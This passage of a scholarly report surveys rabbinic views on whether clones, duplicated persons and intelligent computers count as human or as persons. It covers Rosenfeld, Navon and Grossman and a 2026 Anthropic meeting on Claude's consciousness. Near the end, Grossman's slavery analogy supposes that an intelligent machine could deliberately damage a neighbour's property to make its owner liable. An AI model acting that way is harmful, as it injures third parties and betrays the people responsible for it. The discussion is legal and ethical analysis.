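He then turned to children with only one genetic parent. In parthenogenesis, an egg develops without sperm, so the child is legitimate but has no father, and the mother's husband is its stepfather. A clone grows from an egg whose nucleus scientists have replaced with one from a donor's cell. Rosenfeld proposed three possibilities for its parentage:

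- The woman who carries the clone is its mother, especially if the egg begins to develop inside her.
- The donor of the nucleus is its parent. If the donor is a man, the child may have no legal mother.
- The clone is the donor's delayed twin, so the donor's parents are its parents too.

Rosenfeld was most interested in the twin theory, because it would let people acquire children after they died. A man could clone himself after he and his siblings had divided their father's estate, and the clone might then claim a share. Rosenfeld asked whether the siblings could stop him. In 1977 scientists had cloned frogs but no mammals. They later cloned a sheep from an adult cell, which took 277 attempts according to Bleich, and its birth led to the Orthodox debate over human cloning.

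### Copying a person

Rosenfeld admitted that the last kind of duplication was science fiction, "as was television at the beginning of this century". A machine would scan A, record enough information for an exact copy of his body, and then make the copy. The copy would have all of A's memories up to the scan and believe he was A.

Rosenfeld doubted that the law could recognize the copy as A. The two could own A's property jointly, but that would not settle what to do about A's wife. Rosenfeld preferred to treat each copy as a new individual, with rights like those of a newborn and the status of A's child or twin. Even if nobody could tell which of the two was A, the copy would gain no right to A's identity. He would be like a twin impersonating his brother, though not on purpose.

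A scan that destroys A is therefore murder, even if an identical copy appears immediately. If A dies after being recorded, he remains dead even if a person is reconstructed from the recording, because that person would be somebody else. The recording is only a "blueprint", as the genes in one of A's cells are a blueprint for a clone.

The problem of A's wife explains why the law could not recognize two A's at once, but not why a copy is a stranger when the original no longer exists and nobody else claims the marriage. To call that case murder, Rosenfeld also had to assume that whether the copy is A cannot depend on whether the original survives. This is plausible, since one recording could produce five copies and they could not all be A, but he did not argue for it. The ruling also implies that when he located identity in the brain, he meant the particular brain and not the memories in it,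 because the copy has the memories too.

He warned against duplicating people lightly. He quoted a rabbinic saying that a man stamps many coins and they are all alike, while God stamps everyone with the stamp of Adam and no two are the same, because otherwise a man might see a beautiful house or a beautiful woman and say, "It is mine."

### Three computers

Rosenfeld applied the same rules to machines. If someone loads one program into several identical computers, each becomes a distinct artificial intelligence. If we turn one off, "one could say that we have 'killed' it", even though a perfect recording of its program still exists. He compared this to the case where A has died but a recording of him survives. He added that the criteria for legal death would have to be very different for computers, since they have no breath or heartbeat to check.

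In the same discussion, Rosenfeld said that we "might not" regard someone who is frozen but revivable as legally dead. He had been firmer in 1967, when he called it "safe to conclude" that such a person is not legally dead. The two rules can conflict for a computer. Rosenfeld did not discuss such a case, and the following example is this report's analysis.

Suppose that computers X, Y and Z start with the same program, run for a year and learn different things, and that all three are intelligent enough to be halakhically human. Their owner erases X and keeps only the original program. He saves Y's complete state, including everything it has learned, and switches Y off. He leaves Z running.

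| Computer | Rule for copies and recordings | Rule for people who can be revived |
|---|---|---|
| X: erased | Dead; reloading the program makes a new individual | Dead; nothing can restore what it had learned |
| Y: off, with its state saved | Dead, if the saved state is only a blueprint | Not dead, if restarting it brings back the same individual |
| Z: running | Alive, but not a replacement for X | Alive |

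X and Z are straightforward, but Y could be compared to either a frozen patient or a dead man with a recording. Y is like a frozen patient in that the same machine continues from where it stopped when the owner restarts it. But the owner could also load Y's saved state into a fourth computer. By Rosenfeld's rule, that computer would be a new individual, even though it would have exactly the same memories as Y. The rule therefore works only if the hardware counts as Y's body. Rosenfeld could separate freezing from recording in humans because a frozen patient keeps his own brain, but Y's saved state might be both the preserved individual and the blueprint for a copy.

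Rosenfeld's remark about killing is most convincing if it refers to a computer like X. He mentioned a surviving recording of the program, and a program need not include what the computer has learned since it started. Switching off Y looks more like freezing someone, and the killing would happen if the owner later deleted the saved state. In 1967 Rosenfeld also argued that the duty to save life applies to a frozen patient and overrides the ban on delaying burial. If Y is like a frozen patient, its owner would seem to have a duty to keep the saved state safe, and perhaps to turn the computer back on.

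## Later Orthodox use, from cloning to AI

Rosenfeld ended his 1977 discussion of intelligent computers by hoping that such questions would "begin to receive serious attention". About twenty years later, cloning led Orthodox writers to return to the question of who is human. In 2000 the biologist John Loike published the article "Is a Human Clone a Golem?" Three years later he and Rabbi Moshe Tendler proposed a general definition of a human being, which also has consequences for computers.

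### Three ways to be human

Loike and Tendler set out their definition in *Ma Adam Va-Teda-Ehu* (2003), an article in *Tradition*. Loike and Tendler, in *Revisiting the Definition of Homo Sapiens*, had also recommended the Talmud to bioethicists as a source of biological, cultural and genetic criteria for the human species. A class sheet on Sefaria quotes the proposal from *Tradition*, which is that a human being must have at least one of three characteristics:

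- having formed within a human or been born from one
- expressing moral intelligence
- being able to produce offspring with a human.

Navon, who builds on the article, takes it to mean that any one of these criteria is enough. He reports that Loike and Tendler thought even a clone that developed entirely in an incubator would meet the first criterion, as long as its cells came from a human. They added that no disease, behavior or genetic manipulation can take away human status, which is consistent with the rulings Rosenfeld cited on deformed newborns and deaf-mutes.

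The third criterion comes from the Tosefta, an early rabbinic collection, which states that humans and animals cannot make each other pregnant. Loike and Tendler reasoned that anything able to have children with a human must be human. The criterion would make the synthetic baby, or "android", that Rosenfeld imagined in 1966 human if it could eventually have children with an ordinary person. It would also settle the status of Rashi's mermen, which Rosenfeld had left open. But Rosenfeld had also imagined the offspring of a human and an ape, and if such a child were born, the criterion would make the ape human. It would be more sensible to conclude that the Tosefta was wrong about the biology.

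Moral intelligence is the only one of the three that a computer could have. Rosenfeld left intelligence undefined, so he could not say exactly why a signing chimpanzee falls short. Under Loike and Tendler's criterion, the reason is that a chimpanzee can presumably sign without knowing good from evil. Navon finds the source for this criterion in Genesis 3:22, where God says that man has come to know good and evil. Rashi explains that this knowledge makes humans unique among the creatures on earth.

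If one criterion is enough, a computer with moral intelligence is human. Rosenfeld reached the same conclusion in 1977, but he had to argue that human manufacture might replace human parentage, and his support for this was thin. Under Loike and Tendler's later definition, a being with moral intelligence doesn't need parents or a substitute for them. The difficulty is then deciding whether a machine that gives good moral advice has moral intelligence or only produces the right sentences.

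Loike, Bedzow and Tendler discussed the design of new organisms in *Halakhic Issues Related to Synthetic Biology* (2021). Navon applied the three criteria to computers.

### Persons who are not human

Mois Navon, like Rosenfeld, is a rabbi with a career in computing. He was one of the four developers of the first chip from Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems. His 2025 chapter on AI personhood cites Rosenfeld's 1977 article in two notes. One lists it among writings on whether Jewish law permits cloning, an odd choice because Rosenfeld was mainly interested in who a clone's parents would be.

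The other note concerns authorities who held that no human can bring a soul down into a golem. Navon cites Bleich's reading that one of them, the *Hesed le-Avraham*, attributed this to the limited power of *Sefer Yetzirah*. This might leave room for modern attempts, and Navon adds that Rosenfeld "also makes this conjecture". Rosenfeld's conjecture was slightly different. He suggested that technology might escape the rule requiring a sinless maker, but he did not say in that passage that it might obtain a soul for a machine.

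Navon agrees that a computer could have the moral status of a human being, but he does not cite Rosenfeld for the idea. He also describes R. Zeira as giving the golem a Turing Test and connects the test with Rashi's "intelligence and speech". Rosenfeld had made that connection in 1966, in an article that Navon does not mention.

The chapter starts from the statement in Genesis that God created humans in the divine image. Jewish commentators have identified this image with reason, free will, creativity, morality and dominion over nature, among other things. Navon argues that most of these are abilities of the *neshamah*, or soul, so the soul must be what makes someone a person. He then identifies the soul with what philosophers now call the mind or human-level consciousness. He points out that John Locke discussed consciousness in similar terms in the seventeenth century, and that many writers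 use "mind" and "soul" interchangeably.

This identification is the weakest part of the theory. Navon accepts in a note that a baby born without most of its brain, or a patient in an irreversible coma, has a soul even if no consciousness is perceptible, because a human mother gave birth to them. So consciousness is not necessary for having a soul. Navon still needs it to be sufficient, but a follower of R. Moshe Cordovero, who denied that a golem could have a soul, could reply that a conscious machine has none either.

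Navon next distinguishes a person, who has a human-level soul, from a human, who has both that soul and a human body. In his view, meeting either the first or the third of Loike and Tendler's criteria shows that a being has both, while moral intelligence shows only that it has the soul. A computer with moral intelligence would therefore be a person but not a human. It would have a human's moral responsibilities and protections, but it would belong to a different species and could not marry a human.

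Navon's theory differs from the views of Loike and Tendler, who offered moral intelligence as a way of being human, and of Rosenfeld, who wrote that an intelligent golem would be human "in all respects". It avoids the problem Rosenfeld created by treating legal humanity as a single status. On Navon's theory, killing a conscious computer can be murder even if the computer cannot marry. But apart from marriage, he does not explain which laws depend on being a person and which on being human. He does not say, for example, whether his non-human person could convert to Judaism or count toward a minyan. R. Gershon Leiner, one of his main sources on the golem, held that a complete artificial man would count for everything, though he was thinking of a man with a body like Adam's.

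### What a conversation can prove

Rosenfeld's and Navon's criteria give different results for a machine that talks exactly like a person but experiences nothing. In 1966 Rosenfeld was willing to treat intelligence as the visible sign of a soul. For Navon, a machine without consciousness is not a person, however well it talks. The table applies the different criteria to this machine and three other cases.

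| Case | Rosenfeld | Loike and Tendler's criteria | Navon |
|---|---|---|---|
| An android from synthetic egg and sperm, able to have children with a human | Human, if intelligent | Human | A person and a human |
| A merman, able to have children with a human | Open | Human | A person and a human |
| A conscious computer with moral intelligence | Conceivably human | Human | A person, but not a human |
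| A computer that talks perfectly but experiences nothing | Conceivably human | Depends on whether moral intelligence requires experience | Neither |

Navon writes that it has become widely accepted since the success of large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that conversation cannot establish human-level consciousness. Researchers have devised many modified versions of the Turing test, but he finds none of them conclusive. Navon notes that Turing himself recognized that his test could not verify subjective experience.

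Rosenfeld's version of the test set no limit on the questioning, which made it much harder to pass than a test based on an ordinary chat. A program that fools most people for a few minutes would not qualify if an expert could expose it after a month. No number of conversations could prove that a machine had passed, because the next interrogator might find a question that exposed it. But Navon's objection applies to unlimited questioning as well, because a longer conversation only gives the interrogator more behavior to judge, and the disagreement is over whether behavior is the right kind of evidence.

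Navon then has to explain why R. Zeira seems to have relied on a conversation before destroying the golem. He suggests that R. Zeira may have had a supernatural ability to tell whether the golem had the potential for speech that a human mute has. Or, as Leiner held, R. Zeira already knew that his friends had made the golem and spoke to it only to check. Navon also cites R. Asher Weiss's remark that the command "return to your dust" would have done nothing to a real human.

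Weiss's parenthetical remark weakens Rosenfeld's argument that R. Zeira would not have destroyed a human being. If the command was harmless to humans, R. Zeira could safely have given it without first deciding whether the golem was human, and its collapse would have proved that it was not. Computers offer no equivalent test, because the power switch works whether or not the computer is conscious.

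### Could anyone make such a being?

Navon assumes that a conscious machine is possible. R. Yuval Cherlow, an Israeli writer on religious ethics, denied this in a 2017 answer to a reader. Grossman quotes him as saying that, on the "accepted faith-based position", artificial intelligence indistinguishable from human intelligence "will never be created". Cherlow added that intelligence is only part of human nature. He thought the research permissible unless someone could point clearly to the harm it would do.

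Cherlow's prediction and his remark about human nature are independent. If a laboratory built a machine with every human intellectual ability, the prediction would be wrong, but he could still say that the machine lacked the rest of what makes someone human. That would contradict Rosenfeld, who required only intelligence. Grossman doubts that there is an accepted position. He concludes that the classical sources do not directly address the question, that the Torah seems to contain no core dogma about it, and that Jewish theology would probably have little trouble accommodating a machine with general intelligence.

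Weiss also doubts that people can create life by natural means. The medieval commentator Meiri thought it possible, which Weiss finds "wondrous beyond my comprehension". Weiss cites Nachmanides, a thirteenth-century commentator, on the plagues in Egypt. Pharaoh's magicians could turn water to blood and bring frogs up from the river, which required nothing new, but they could not turn dust into gnats, because only God can create in this way. Weiss also cites a midrash that all the people in the world together could not make a single gnat and give it a soul.

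Grossman is not convinced. He points out that a modern editor of Nachmanides reads the passage the opposite way, as saying that the magicians could have made gnats but God prevented them on that occasion. Meiri, a rationalist, was in any case not bound by Nachmanides, a kabbalist. Grossman also thinks it is difficult to derive authoritative theology from one midrash.

Navon cites Weiss's view that the method of creation is irrelevant, which helps the case for computers by removing the objection that they have no parents. Navon does not mention that Weiss also denies that science can produce a living creature by its own means. Together, the two views imply that a manufactured person would have full status if one existed, but that no laboratory will ever make one. Weiss's denial may not cover computers, however, because it concerns living creatures, and a computer could conceivably be intelligent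 without being alive.

Grossman's survey of AI and synthetic biology is much longer than Rosenfeld's discussion of computers and covers many of the same golem texts. He writes that he knows of no large body of rabbinic literature on the subject, and singles out a 2019 paper by R. Daniel Nevins of the Conservative movement. He never mentions Rosenfeld, although he cites other articles from *Tradition*.

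Grossman does, however, take up two matters that Rosenfeld had raised and dropped. In 1966 Rosenfeld expected an intelligent robot to claim free will. Grossman finds support for such a claim in Gersonides, a fourteenth-century philosopher who held that any intelligent being must have free choice. Gersonides believed that minds without ordinary bodies move the stars and planets. These minds are free but always choose the good, because they lack the conflicting impulses that humans have from being partly made of matter. Grossman infers that, according to Gersonides, a truly intelligent machine would have free will, but he cannot tell whether it would also have human temptations. It would be made of ordinary matter, but perhaps its mind would not be tied to that matter as ours is.

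Grossman also asks whether anyone should make such a being, a question Rosenfeld had not asked. He finds the Talmud's story ambiguous, since one rabbi thought it worthwhile to create a man and another destroyed him at once. R. Tzadok ha-Kohen, who feared that golems would grow dangerous, concluded that people should create one only for a particular need and return it to dust immediately afterward. Applying this rule to machines is disturbing if R. Tzadok also regarded the golem as human, as both Grossman and Bleich believe.

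### Reasonable doubt about Claude

Navon thinks that no test can settle whether a machine is conscious, so he turns to the Talmudic principle *safeika d'oraita l'chumra*, which requires a person in doubt about a biblical law to follow the stricter course. Under this principle, if there is reasonable doubt about whether a machine has human-level consciousness, people must treat it fully as a person, because otherwise they might be guilty of murder or of inflicting pain. He also suggests that such doubt would be enough to prohibit enslaving it.

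Rosenfeld asked whether a machine was intelligent enough to be human, but Navon's rule requires only that people cannot reasonably rule out its being conscious. The rule therefore depends on what counts as reasonable, which Navon does not define. He also warns against treating mindless machines as persons, since people might give up difficult human relationships for easy artificial ones, or even sacrifice humans to save humanoids. His own rule could lead to such sacrifices, because a rescuer in a burning building who had to treat a machine that might be conscious as a full person would have no reason to save the human first. A weaker rule could forbid harming the machine while still giving priority to known persons, but Navon does not propose one.

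Navon does ask for some consideration toward machines that are certainly mindless. The Bible forbids priests to go up to the altar by steps, so that they do not expose themselves to the stones. The rabbis explained this rule as a way to teach people to respect one another. Navon argues that if stones deserve such consideration for the sake of our character, a machine that acts like a human deserves more.

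In April 2026 Navon had a chance to apply these ideas. According to ynet's *אנשים יוצרים קשר רגשי עם הבינה המלאכותית, אבל ה–AI לא חי* (2026), a Hebrew interview with him published that October, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, invited twenty religious scholars and thinkers to its San Francisco headquarters for two days. They included Christians, Muslims, Hindus, Sikhs and Baha'is, and Navon attended as an Orthodox rabbi. Each had received a copy of the company's "constitution", which sets out how Claude should behave. The company asked them which human qualities Claude should have and which it should limit.

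Navon told the interviewer that people at Anthropic, led by its co-founder Chris Olah, believe that Claude is conscious in a way that gives it human moral status. He disagrees. He said Claude is a very sophisticated machine with no subjective experience, which uses statistics to join letters together so quickly that it seems to understand. Olah had described "emotional vectors", patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to states such as love, shame or anger, and the staff showed the visitors how they could turn these up or down. Navon replied that this was only a functional psychology, without consciousness.

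His account of the company's view may be too strong. When he paraphrases what the staff told him, they sound less certain. They found it strange, and felt they could not ignore behavior so much like a human being's. That is closer to doubt than to belief, and under his own rule, reasonable doubt would be enough to require treating Claude as a person. So he has to show that their doubt is unreasonable. He cannot do this by pointing out that Claude is a machine, because he accepts in his chapter that a machine could be conscious. He also cannot do it by saying that Claude works by statistics, unless he can explain why nothing that works this way could have experiences.

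R. Yaakov Emden had made a similar claim about Rava's golem when he compared it to a trained dog. But his evidence that the golem did not understand was its inability to speak, which Claude does not share.

Navon also challenged Anthropic's founders: "If you believe that Claude is human, you are in effect employing slaves." Two years earlier, Grossman had used the law of slavery to ask who pays for the damage an intelligent machine does. In the Mishnah, the Sadducees, an ancient Jewish sect, complain that owners must pay for damage done by their oxen but not by their slaves. The Pharisees, their opponents, answer that a slave has intelligence and, if angered, could burn a neighbor's grain to make his master pay. Grossman argues that an intelligent machine could do the same, so its owner might be exempt as well. If so, a company that believed its model had a mind might have duties to the model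 that it would not have to a tool, but less responsibility for the harm the model caused.

Grossman also sees a strong argument for liability, because without it nobody has a financial reason to make these machines safe. He notes that rabbis have sometimes imposed liability for the sake of public order where the ordinary rules would not.
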